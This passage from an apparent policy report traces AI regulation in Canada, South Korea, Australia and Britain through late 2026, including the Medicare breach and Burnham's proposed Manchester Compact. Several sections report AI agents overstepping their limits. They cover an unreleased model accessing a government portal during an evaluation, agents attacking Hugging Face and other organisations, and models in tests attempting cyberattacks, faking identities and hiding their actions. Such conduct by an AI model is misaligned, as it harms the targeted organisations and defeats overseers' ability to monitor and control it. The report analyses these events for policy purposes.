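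The Canadian AI Safety Institute continued its work after Carney replaced Trudeau. Trudeau's government had founded it in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, and under Carney it became a partner in the Alignment Project, the British institute's fund for outside research. In 2026 a British minister still named Canada as a member of the international network of institutes. The Canadian institute did not depend on the bill, so it lost no powers when the bill lapsed, but it had no power to make a developer hand over a model.

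### South Korea's law outlived its president

President Yoon Suk Yeol co-hosted the Seoul summit in May 2024. On 3 December he declared martial law, which the National Assembly forced him to lift within hours, and on 14 December the Assembly impeached him. Twelve days later it passed the AI Basic Act with support from both main parties. The government promulgated the law on 21 January 2025, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. By then the Constitutional Court had removed Yoon from office, and Lee Jae-myung, whom Yoon had narrowly beaten in 2022, had won the election to replace him.

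Lee had little reason to undo the law. His Democratic Party held a majority in the Assembly and had voted for the Act. Much of the Act also promotes the AI industry, for example by supporting data centres and the supply of training data, which suited Lee's goal of making South Korea one of the world's top three AI powers.

The Act has three main sets of duties. Companies that offer generative AI must tell users that they are dealing with AI and label what it produces. Providers of "high-impact" systems, in areas such as health care, energy, hiring and lending, must manage risks, explain results as far as technically possible and keep a person in charge. Article 32 covers the most capable systems, those trained with more computation than a threshold that the government sets by decree. Their developers must:

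- identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life;
- set up a way to monitor safety incidents and respond to them;
- report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

The South Korean government set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's, and added further conditions. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is above the EU threshold but well below the Korean one. When the Act took effect, officials said they knew of no model that met all the conditions, so the duties closest to the Bletchley agenda may have applied to nobody at first.

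The penalties are also small. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, compared with a maximum of at least €15 million under the EU's rules for general-purpose models. The ministry can fine a developer for neglecting its Article 32 duties only if the developer disobeys an order to correct the problem. Lee's government also promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines, so companies faced no fines for neglecting their duties throughout 2026.

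The EU amended its law to postpone its high-risk rules, whereas South Korea kept its Act's start date and delayed the penalties. Companies that want to comply therefore at least know what South Korea expects of them, and the government can start enforcing the Act without another vote in the National Assembly. So far, though, companies that don't comply have faced almost as little risk of a penalty in South Korea as in the EU.

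The Act also gives South Korea's AI Safety Institute, founded in November 2024, a legal basis. Kyle had promised the British institute one too, but it still lacks it.

### Australia drops its guardrails

Anthony Albanese's Labor government published its plan for mandatory AI rules in September 2024. The plan defined high-risk AI and set out ten "guardrails" and three options for making them compulsory, according to AMTIL's *The Federal Government is introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024). The guardrails included testing, human oversight and record-keeping, and the most ambitious option was a single AI law for the whole economy. Ministers also proposed to cover advanced general-purpose models, because nobody can foresee all their uses. In an Australian Government release (2024), Ed Husic, then industry minister, said that Australians wanted stronger protections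 and that "we've listened". The release gave the public four weeks to comment.

A Senate committee went further that November, calling for dedicated legislation on high-risk uses of AI, according to iTnews' *Gov should regulate 'high-risk' uses of AI, inquiry finds*. It also wanted general-purpose models, such as the one behind ChatGPT, classed as high-risk. The Australian Government (2026) did not table its reply until 1 April 2026, after it had already set the guardrails aside.

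Labor won a larger majority in May 2025. Husic lost his place in the government, and Tim Ayres took over the industry portfolio. The Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, then urged ministers to pause the guardrails until they had reviewed existing laws. It feared that new rules could stifle a potential A$116 billion gain to the economy, according to *Australia to 'Accelerate' Broad Adoption of AI Under New National Plan*.

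Ministers followed that advice in the National AI Plan of 2 December 2025. Johnson (2025), in *Mandatory AI guardrails put 'on hold' with the release of national plan*, wrote that the government had given business what it wanted while partly meeting trade unions' demands. In the plan's safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe*, the Australian Government relied on existing law and narrower measures, such as industry codes under the Online Safety Act and a review of AI in health care.

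A week before the plan, the government announced an AI Safety Institute to evaluate new capabilities, share information and support "timely actions" on risks, according to the Australian Government's *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute* (2025). In Seoul eighteen months earlier, Australia had endorsed cooperation between such institutes without having one of its own. Within about a week, ministers kept that promise and shelved their main proposal for binding rules. The institute was much easier to deliver than the rules because it cost companies nothing and needed no vote in Parliament.

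### The change of course in July 2026

Albanese's government began returning to regulation before it knew about the Medicare breach. In early July 2026, Andrew Charlton, the assistant technology minister, indicated that the government was considering new regulatory powers and stronger enforcement, according to Kate Chaney's *Labor signals stronger approach to AI risks* (2026), from the website of an independent MP. Charlton distinguished everyday harms, such as those from automated decisions, from the new risks of frontier AI. The law firm Maddocks notes that he included misalignment among the frontier risks.

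On 15 July Albanese announced a set of Australian Standards for AI and an Office of AI in his department to prepare them. He expected to legislate early in 2027. White & Case's *Australian AI Update* called the plan a reversal of the move towards voluntary standards. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, said in Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot* that she was not surprised, because voluntary standards "aren't doing a lot".

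The July plan was mostly about data centres, though. The detailed obligations in the Prime Minister of Australia's *AI in Australia's interests* are for large data centres to pay for their own new power supply and grid connections, reduce demand when the grid needs it and use as little water as possible. The government also promised artists control over whether companies train AI on their work. The plan mentioned safety mainly as one of several requirements to check, and promised a separate list of consumer safety priorities, which the Australian Government released later that month. In August, Albanese and state and territory leaders discussed a framework that would set minimum requirements for large data centres, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Meeting of National Cabinet*.

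Greens senator David Shoebridge objected that the Office of AI would have no statutory powers, while opposition leader Angus Taylor expected "more bureaucracy" and slower adoption of AI, SBS reports. Shoebridge was right about the lack of statutory powers, and the office does not supervise AI companies. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI* describes a body that coordinates other parts of government and designs the legislation.

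### The Medicare breach

On 18 June 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model accessed non-public statistics on a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI said that the model was looking for answers during an evaluation and did not reach personal health records. The company learned of the breach in August, while reviewing past incidents after its agents' attack on Hugging Face. It told the Australian government on 10 September, twelve weeks after the breach, by writing to a public email address that staff checked only once a day, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

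Albanese made the breach public in late September. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules* reports breaches of four government websites in all, while Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* says that agents accessed data on at least five federal and state sites, and that only some of this data was non-public.

The information was not very sensitive, and Albanese later called the direct implications minor. The delay did more political damage. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had met Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles in early September and had not mentioned the breach. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said Altman had not yet heard of it, although others at OpenAI had. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts showing delays and worries in Canberra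 too.

A parliamentary committee on AI questioned Kwon in Sydney on 6 October. Parliament had set up the committee in August, not in response to the breach, but the breach gave it an obvious test case. Kwon apologised and called the intrusion "not super-sophisticated". He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered it if OpenAI had not sent the email. This was probably the most useful statement at the hearing, because it meant the government had been depending on the company to report itself.

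Kwon said OpenAI would support mandatory disclosure, since it had been trying to invent a standard for itself. Anthropic's regional head of policy was also open to such a law, and its head of safeguards said the company had found no breaches of Australian government systems. Neither company risked much by taking this position. Both have agreed to be the main customer of large Australian data centres that still need approval, so they had good reason to cooperate, and reporting an incident is less of a burden on a developer than delaying a model.

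### The duties announced in November

The committee wrote to Albanese on 12 October with early advice. It wanted the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies, and to let companies train new models in Australia only if security agencies got early access to them, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). The access condition would give Australia some leverage over developers that want its land and renewable energy, but a company could avoid it by training its models elsewhere.

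The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) reports an accusation that the government vetted the letter before the committee sent it. If so, the letter is weaker evidence that Parliament pushed ministers to act, because ministers may have helped shape the advice they then followed.

On 10 November Albanese announced that the AI standards would include binding duties for frontier companies and that a new regulator would enforce them. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), from an Australian law firm, lists what companies would have to do:

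- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment;
- identify and manage serious risks from their models;
- allow independent evaluation;
- notify the government of incidents rapidly;
- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks;
- respond to new standards and rules as the technology changes.

Most of Australia's duties resemble the Seoul commitments for companies or the EU's code of practice, but they do not yet include a risk threshold at which a company must hold a model back. The government has also not decided which models count as frontier AI, when the duties start or how large the "significant penalties" will be.

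The Medicare breach shows how much depends on the law's wording. If "rapidly" means within days of discovery, OpenAI would have had to report the breach in August, perhaps a month earlier than it did. It could not have reported in June because it did not yet know. Only better monitoring during tests, which comes under the duty on security controls, would have closed that gap of about two months. The model was also unreleased, so Australia would need to write its law to cover tests that a company runs abroad. Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act covers such tests.

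The government also accepted all 18 recommendations from its agencies' rapid review of the breach, though it has not published the full review. One was to consider criminal penalties for "egregious regulatory non-compliance". Another, described in Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, was a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if a model it developed caused harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent. Prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone at the company intended the harm, which they could hardly do when an agent acts in a way nobody intended. Mayger (2026), in *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies*, reports that the government was already writing the bills to create the regulator.

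The committee's final report came out by 24 November, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. It contains 46 recommendations, and Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026) explains the main ones. Evaluators would work inside a developer with "employee-like access" to its systems. Companies that train models abroad could meet the requirement through the network of safety institutes. Regulators could not penalise a company using information it was required to disclose about an incident, though they could still investigate independently. The November announcement had left out this protection, which would make companies less afraid to report early.

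The suggestion about the network is optimistic, since its members have no right to examine one another's companies. Within Australia, the government wants its AI Safety Institute to assess models, but the Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the qualified people would come from.

### Did the breach change Australian policy?

Charlton and Albanese announced Australia's return to binding rules in July, two months before OpenAI's email, so the breach did not prompt it. The public was already wary. In an August survey by JWS Research, 44% of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17% saw it as an opportunity.

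The breach probably changed what the rules would cover. In July and August, ministers had talked mainly about electricity, water and copyright. After the breach, they added duties for frontier developers, a regulator and possible criminal offences. They might have added some of these anyway, because Charlton had already raised frontier risks, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents had attacked other organisations too. But the government released the recommendations from its review of the breach on the day it announced the new duties, and The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) linked the two. An intrusion into Medicare is also much easier to explain to voters than one into a platform for AI developers.

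Australia's new duties apply only to the few companies that build frontier models, while the guardrails it planned in 2024 would have applied to hospitals, employers and many other users of high-risk AI. The new plan is closer to the bill that Britain promised but never published. It also divides business less, because most companies that opposed the guardrails would have no duties under it.

### What the three countries have in common

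In each country, the stage a law had reached mattered more than who was in power. South Korea's Act was already law when Yoon was removed from office, so his successor would have needed a new vote to stop it. Canada's bill had not passed and lapsed without anyone voting against it, so Carney's government could drop it by not reintroducing it. Albanese's proposed guardrails had never become a bill, which made them the easiest to abandon, and he did so seven months after winning an election.

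South Korea's AI law survived the change of government, but the government is not yet issuing fines under it, and its duties for frontier models may not have applied to any model at first. Lee or a later president can lower the threshold for those duties or end the grace period on fines by executive decision, whereas Canada would have to start again with a new bill in Parliament.

Like Britain, all three governments kept or founded a safety institute while their plans for regulation changed. Institutes are cheap and can help companies as well as governments, so a leader who wants investment has little reason to close one.

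Australia's new duties were still a promise at the start of December 2026, and until they become law Albanese can drop them as easily as he dropped the guardrails. He plans to legislate early in 2027, which would leave time to pass them before the next federal election, due by 2028.

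## Britain's return to AI safety under Andy Burnham

Andy Burnham, a former mayor of Greater Manchester, replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister on 20 July 2026 without an election. The Labour government had promised a law on frontier AI in 2024 but left it out of its programme two months before Burnham took over. He said little about AI at first. By the end of November he had warned MPs that the technology might advance faster than people could control it, and had made an international agreement on AI safety the main aim of Britain's 2027 G20 presidency.

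### The technology department disappears

Burnham's first decisions seemed to make AI a lower priority. He dissolved the technology department, which had been responsible for the bill and the AI Security Institute, and moved its AI work to the centre of government. Kanishka Narayan, previously a junior technology minister, became AI minister and attended Cabinet.

Burnham did not intend this as a way of giving AI more attention. In November he told MPs that he "had to be persuaded" to put an AI minister in the Cabinet, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. He said he was now "extremely relieved" to have done so, and credited Narayan with greatly improving his colleagues' understanding of AI. The new arrangement may have brought AI to the prime minister's attention faster than a separate department would have, but events gave him plenty of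 other reasons to take notice.

Campaigners appealed to the new government early. In July, the PoliticsHome opinion article *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* urged it to prepare for the possibility that even the developers of the most advanced systems could not reliably control them.

### The summer's incidents

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face about a week before Burnham became prime minister. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations, and in September Australia revealed the intrusion into its Medicare portal. The AI Security Institute had found similar behaviour in its own tests. Eastern Eye reports that models attempted cyberattacks, created fake identities and hid what they were doing, all without being told to.

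The Hugging Face attack led a House of Commons committee to write to ministers, asking whether companies' voluntary commitments were still enough or whether the government was considering statutory requirements. In the letter, which UK Parliament published, the committee also raised concerns about Matt Clifford, who had written Starmer's AI Opportunities Action Plan and had since been appointed to a global lobbying role.

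The incidents also exposed a gap in Labour's original plan, Peter Kyle's short bill, which would have made developers hand over models for testing before release. The summer's intrusions happened while companies were running their own tests, so a duty to share finished models with the institute would probably not have prevented them. A law would have had to cover how companies contain a model during development, and much of that work takes place outside Britain.

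### Warnings in September

In September, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within ten years at more than 10%. Such estimates are personal judgements that nobody can check against past cases, but his warning was harder to dismiss as an outsider's fear because he worked for a company building the technology.

The warning came up in the Commons, where Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked Burnham about the report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. Burnham acknowledged "risks to national security", according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

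King Charles convened a meeting on AI in mid-September. On 22 September Burnham announced that he would make AI central to the G20 presidency, as ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026) reports. He said everyone had heard the warnings and that elected governments had to make the fundamental decisions about frontier AI. He compared the technology to the first industrial revolution, which began in the north of England and brought workers great suffering before their lives improved. He wanted countries to agree on principles and standards to guarantee transparency and access to models.

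Burnham also announced a partnership with the United States to protect critical infrastructure and praised the institute for working closely with the Americans. But the institute's access to American models was interrupted that month, which showed how much his plans would depend on a government that did not share his aims.

### Two committees ask for a law

Parliament had begun to press for legislation before Burnham's speech. On 14 September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). According to *AI & Human Rights* (Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor, 2026), the report recommended an AI Act and a statutory body that could test new systems before they reach the market and withdraw risky ones. The committee was mainly concerned with discrimination, privacy and people's ability to challenge decisions, so its proposal went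 well beyond frontier models. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor, of the law firm Brabners, doubted whether one body could know enough about sectors as different as health care and legal services.

Ministers did not propose a law in October. Narayan's speech on 12 October included new plans for safeguards but no obligation on developers, an omission the Ada Lovelace Institute complained about. The next day, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee began an inquiry by hearing from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns. It then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

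The companies told MPs that they would not release unsafe models. But the committee found that the companies used different safety thresholds and judged for themselves whether they had met them. Rishi Sunak had described much the same problem before Bletchley. Former employees added that contracts and financial incentives could discourage staff from raising concerns.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published the resulting report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), on 18 November. The committee called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament and a new regulator separate from the institute. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the regulator could require independent checks of safety claims, pause dangerous training and testing, delay or prohibit a model's deployment,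 and suspend a service whose risks the company could not control.

This was much tougher than Kyle's bill. The committee also wanted ministers to define unacceptable harms and the level of risk society should accept. The institute would supply the technical evidence and the regulator would enforce the limits. Such definitions and thresholds were an unmet goal from Seoul, and the committee listed their absence first among ten weaknesses in British safeguards.

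Seven of the committee's 11 members, including its chair, Liam Byrne, belonged to Burnham's party. The committee presented regulation as compatible with growth. It calculated from OECD estimates that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, and argued that businesses, especially small ones, would adopt AI more confidently if they trusted the safeguards. It also hoped that Britain could export its expertise in testing AI. The £400 billion figure depends on wide adoption of AI and does not measure how much a frontier law would add to growth.

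### The institute's letter

Burnham made his most important statement on AI on 30 November, at his first appearance before the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of Commons committees. Two days earlier he had spoken to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind. On 29 November he received a four-page letter from the AI Security Institute's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell. He read parts of it to MPs, and the government published it that afternoon. The institute's site lists it as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

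The letter was mainly about companies using AI to build their next models. The directors wrote that this was already accelerating development, but that how far it would go was "highly uncertain". In the extreme case, known as recursive self-improvement, an AI system would build a more capable successor without human involvement, and that successor could do the same. People might then have no chance to notice a dangerous change in one generation before it shaped the next.

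They believed, though they were highly uncertain, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them. They also wrote that current safety techniques had significant limitations and that there was "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

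*Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) includes a transcript showing that Burnham quoted the directors' doubts in full. His own language was stronger. He said the world was at a "tipping point" where AI could become a technology that caused significant harm, which suggests more knowledge of the timing than the directors claimed to have. The warning still matters despite their uncertainty. If nobody can show that existing methods will control a much more capable system, a government has good reason to ask for better evidence before a company builds one.

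The institute had also measured faster progress in hacking. By February 2026 it had cut its estimate of the doubling time from eight months to under five, and it thought the strongest models since then were improving even faster, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. These figures do not measure how close any company is to removing people from AI research.

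### The attack on the benefits system

Burnham also had a domestic reason to speak that day. A cyberattack had forced the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions, to take some services offline, though benefit payments continued. He told MPs that its speed and nature indicated that the attackers had used AI tools. Investigators had not established who was responsible, and there was no evidence that anyone had taken personal data.

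He also said organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. The centre had already warned that Britain should prepare for an AI-powered attack on critical national infrastructure within two years. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* notes that he gave no breakdown of the reports. Some of the increase could reflect more awareness of such attacks, or victims being quicker to blame AI, but reporting habits alone are unlikely to explain a change that large.

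Using AI tools to attack a government department is misuse. Such an attack gives ministers little evidence about whether a system could escape its developer's control, which is the risk at the centre of the institute's letter. The two problems need different policies. Stronger defences at the department would help against hackers whatever tools they used, but only developers can change how they train and contain their models. Burnham treated the two problems together, which probably made an unfamiliar risk easier for voters to understand.

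### Four guardrails

10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four principles, or "guardrails", that Burnham proposed as the start of an international agreement. He called it the Manchester Compact, after the city where Britain will host the G20 leaders on 27 and 28 November 2027. The principles cover many of the same subjects as the Commons committee's report, and Byrne welcomed them for that reason, but the committee wanted them backed by legal powers.

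| Guardrail | What Burnham wants | What the Commons committee proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in | A regulator that can pause training, block deployment and suspend services |
| Transparency | Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly | A legal duty to report incidents and near misses |
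| Independent verification | Independent experts check how developers manage risks | Legal powers to obtain access to models and require outside checks |
| AI for good | AI serves science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors | Stronger safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse, and criminal penalties for harmful misuse |

The verification proposal went furthest beyond the earlier summit texts. Burnham told MPs the experts could work inside the AI companies. An evaluator who sees a model during training could notice problems that someone testing the finished product would miss, including problems in models the company never releases. But the evaluator would need the right to publish or report their findings. Byrne pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham answered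 that he had spoken directly to leading figures in the companies, some of whom now thought governments needed to intervene.

The principle of human control is the hardest to disagree with and the least precise. A company could say that a person remains in control because an employee can switch a model off, even if no employee understands what it is doing. Burnham did not set a level of capability at which developers would have to stop, or say who would decide whether they had lost control.

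On the same day, Amodei published a more specific outline for legislation. It included independent tests, government power to block unsafe models, and safety thresholds that companies would have to meet before advancing. He also suggested that companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, so that outsiders would have time to examine each generation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that critics thought even this was too weak, and that two members of the US Congress wanted to ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

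Anthropic has a commercial interest in how governments write such rules, so Amodei's outline is not a neutral standard. But it shows that Burnham could have asked for more and still stayed within what at least one leading developer said it would accept.

### The new committee, the money and the missing bill

Burnham created a Cabinet committee on AI and will chair it himself, so he cannot easily leave disagreements over safety and growth to a junior minister. But the committee is meant to pursue AI's opportunities as well as manage its risks, and it could decide that new obligations for developers would deter too much investment in Britain.

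Downing Street also pointed to £500 million in the Budget for testing frontier AI, building AI-powered cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. It did not give a separate figure for testing. Even without this money, the British institute's annual budget was about eight times that of its American counterpart, according to an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV.

Downing Street named only one bill in its announcement, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The bill would tighten security rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, extend them to data centres and companies that manage other firms' IT, and require reports of serious attacks within 24 hours. Ministers also promised an amendment committing them to review whether the rules should cover government services, a reasonable response to the attack on the benefits system. But the main duties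 Downing Street described fall on organisations that might be attacked. They would not give the institute a right to test a model or allow anyone to stop its release.

According to Cyprus Mail, Burnham acknowledged that the existing approach might not always be sufficient, which leaves room for a frontier AI bill later. The Commons committee asked for a bill in the next session, and a law takes about a year to pass. Unless ministers start soon, Burnham could be asking other leaders to sign the Manchester Compact before Britain has put any of it into law.

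Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactics, argued in ITPro that companies were unlikely to show outsiders everything voluntarily, so Britain should make transparency a condition of operating there. This would give the second guardrail some force, but it would also revive the worry that developers might leave the British market. Developers would find it much harder to avoid a condition that several G20 countries imposed together, which is the best practical argument for seeking an international agreement first.

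### Why Burnham chose the G20

The G20 has advantages over the AI summit series because its members include the United States, China, India and the EU, and it meets every year regardless of the host's interest in AI. Burnham's model is the G20's response to the 2008 financial crisis, when, by his account, it formed small working groups that agreed on principles for each country to implement. Small groups could avoid a weakness of the New Delhi summit, where 90 countries could agree on little about frontier risk.

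The comparison is limited because in 2008 the main economies already had central banks and financial regulators with legal power over banks, so leaders could tell them to apply stricter standards. Britain has no regulator with such power over frontier developers. The EU has one in the AI Office, and Australia has promised one. A G20 agreement would therefore lead to much firmer action in some countries than in others, and Britain's action would be among the weaker unless it passed a law.

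The institute will try to supply the technical part. Downing Street said it would publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 summit in Miami, and offered its expertise to other countries. Common standards could help an Australian regulator and the AI Office judge the same evidence in the same way. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, had called the previous week for more international cooperation in testing new models. Access will be harder to offer than expertise, because the institute examines American models under arrangements that can lapse, and developers may not want it to share what it learns.

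G20 leaders have also agreed on AI before. *The G20's Quiet Rebuttal to the AI Arms Race* (Turobov, 2025) analysed 71 official documents from 2016 to 2024 and found that none described AI governance as a race or a contest between rivals. Under Japan's presidency in 2019, members adopted non-binding AI principles drawn from the OECD's. Later presidencies added subjects such as workers' rights, tourism and bias in hiring. This record makes some kind of text in Manchester fairly likely, but governments find cooperative language easier to use when they have not promised to restrain their own companies.

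### Washington's different agenda

The last two G20 presidencies before Britain's show how difficult a stronger agreement could be. In November 2025, leaders in Johannesburg linked AI to development, reliable information and fairer access. The United States did not attend and refused to join the declaration, according to the Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance*. The other members could go ahead without it because their text was about broad aims, but they could hardly verify the safety of the leading American models without American cooperation.

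The United States took over the G20 presidency for 2026 and cut 16 working groups to four tracks. Its agenda includes AI under the heading of innovation, alongside deregulation and plentiful energy, according to NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda*. *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) cites sources who said in July that Washington had hollowed out the agenda and saw the summit mainly as a setting for a meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. The G20 therefore has the same weakness as the AI summits, because each host can drop its predecessor's priorities. Britain can set new priorities in 2027, but the next host can drop them.

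Trump has rejected the idea behind the Compact more directly. In September he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". Burnham nevertheless told MPs that he was using "President Trump's phrase" when he spoke of guardrails, and said it was important for everyone to talk the same language. This was tactful, but Burnham uses the word to mean outside checks on developers, whereas Trump used it to argue that his own judgement made such checks unnecessary.

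Even the name of the technology could complicate negotiations. In October Washington demanded that the International Monetary Fund's governing committee write "superintelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in a statement, which puzzled several members, according to The Insider's *Трамп исключил глав МВФ и Всемирного банка из числа участников саммита G20*. If the Compact had to use "superintelligence" for all AI, not only for systems more capable than people, negotiators would need another way to specify which systems the strictest rules cover.

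Britain could get American support by weakening the text, as the Indian hosts did in New Delhi. It could also seek a narrower agreement on security, for example on sharing information quickly about dangerous incidents. The Trump administration kept working with the British institute on security after refusing to sign the Paris statement, so a security agreement seems more realistic than a shared rule on when to stop development, though it would cover only part of what Burnham has asked for.

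AI will also compete with other subjects for leaders' time. An official familiar with the preparations named debt and international finance among the British presidency's main concerns, according to Portfolio's *Nem hívja meg Amerika az IMF és a Világbank vezetőit* (2026). Britain plans to invite the heads of the IMF and the World Bank to Manchester, after the United States left them out of the Miami summit. A presidency can pursue both subjects, but leaders have only two days together, and many indebted countries will care more about the cost of borrowing than about American AI laboratories.

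Burnham accepted that the world could not wait until November 2027 to act. The speed at which AI companies are moving supports his view. Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, told the BBC that he expected many hacking incidents during 2027, some extremely severe. The Geneva AI summit in June is an earlier chance for an agreement, but the Swiss have chosen a broad agenda and will not invite heads of government to negotiate one.

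*The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (Ceballos, 2026) reports that the summit will take place on 14 and 15 December at a golf resort that Trump's family owns. Burnham wants to begin discussing his guardrails there, when Britain takes over the presidency. He has not asked the other leaders to adopt them in Miami, so the Compact would not necessarily have failed if the summit's final text omitted them.

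## Why the agendas changed: four explanations tested against the cases

In November 2026 Andy Burnham and Anthony Albanese both called for independent checks on frontier developers. Within the previous year, Labour governments in Britain and Australia, including Albanese's own, had set aside their plans for binding AI rules. An explanation of why governments retreated from the goals of 2023 and 2024 therefore also has to allow for some of those goals returning.

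### Four explanations

1. New governments brought new priorities. Elections and party revolts removed the people who had made the promises, and their successors wanted something else. In Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026), two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying name the European far right, which gained seats in 2024, among those who helped the Commission weaken digital laws.

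2. The US administration that took office in January 2025 made regulation more costly for its allies. Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons technology committee, suspected this in Britain. According to Jackson (2025), in *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*, her committee asked the science minister whether the AI bill was missing because JD Vance and Elon Musk had criticised Europe's approach.

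3. Governments competed for investment, and companies lobbied them for looser rules. CEPA describes governments that by 2026 saw AI less as a hazard than as "an economic asset to win".

4. The consensus of 2023 was thin from the start. Whitfield called the industry's commitments "voluntary and fragile" in 2024, before most of the later changes, and warned that France could unravel what governments had achieved at Bletchley.

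### The order of events

| Date | What happened | Trump's election |
|---|---|---|
| By mid-2024 | France plans a summit with safety in one of five tracks | Before |
| June 2024 | Voters move the European Parliament to the right | Before |
| July 2024 | Labour wins in Britain and makes a vague promise of AI legislation | Before |
| September 2024 | Mario Draghi reports on EU competitiveness; Australia proposes mandatory guardrails | Before |
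| 5 November 2024 | Donald Trump wins the US presidential election | – |
| 6 November 2024 | Peter Kyle says Britain will legislate within a year | After |
| December 2024 | South Korea passes its AI Basic Act | After |
| January 2025 | Canada's AI bill lapses; Britain launches its AI Opportunities Action Plan; Trump takes office | After |
| February 2025 | Paris summit; the Commission announces the withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive; press reports say Britain has delayed its bill | After |
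| July 2025 | The Commission refuses to pause the AI Act | After |
| November 2025 | The Commission proposes to delay the high-risk rules | After |
| December 2025 | Australia shelves its guardrails | After |
| January 2026 | South Korea's Act takes effect | After |
| February 2026 | New Delhi summit | After |
| May 2026 | The King's Speech leaves out AI | After |
| June 2026 | Washington blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest models; the European Parliament approves the delay | After |
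| July 2026 | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face; Albanese announces AI standards; Burnham takes office | After |
| November 2026 | Australia announces duties for frontier developers; Burnham proposes the Manchester Compact | After |

Trump's victory came too late to explain France's choice of theme, Draghi's report or the weak wording of the first King's Speech. Most of the concrete retreats came after he took office, as one would expect if American pressure caused them. But the timing would be the same if governments had changed their minds during 2024 and then needed a year or so to act.

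### Would the old governments have acted differently?

Changes of leader explain little of the change in agendas. Emmanuel Macron and Narendra Modi had led France and India since well before the Bletchley summit, and Ursula von der Leyen ran the European Commission throughout. In Australia, Anthony Albanese shelved binding rules and later returned to them while remaining prime minister. South Korea kept its AI law after a new president took office.

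If Rishi Sunak had won the 2024 British election, he would probably have continued with voluntary testing and perhaps prepared a bill for later. Britain would then have reached May 2026 in much the same position, with a well-funded institute and no AI law. Labour's victory changed the government's promises but did not lead Parliament to pass a law.

Canada best supports the view that new leaders mattered, even though the same party stayed in power. Mark Carney's minister openly rejected the emphasis of the old bill. But the bill might have failed under Justin Trudeau too, because it had not left its first committee by January 2025 and an election was due by that October. Carney did not rule out legislation altogether. In *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) saw signs that his government might propose a new bill on trust and data privacy.

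In the EU, the technical standards would have been late whoever sat in Parliament, so a delay was likely. A Parliament further to the left might have accepted the delay but rejected some of the other changes. The Social Democrats called the Commission's digital package unacceptable deregulation, but the AI part later passed its first vote in Parliament with very little opposition.

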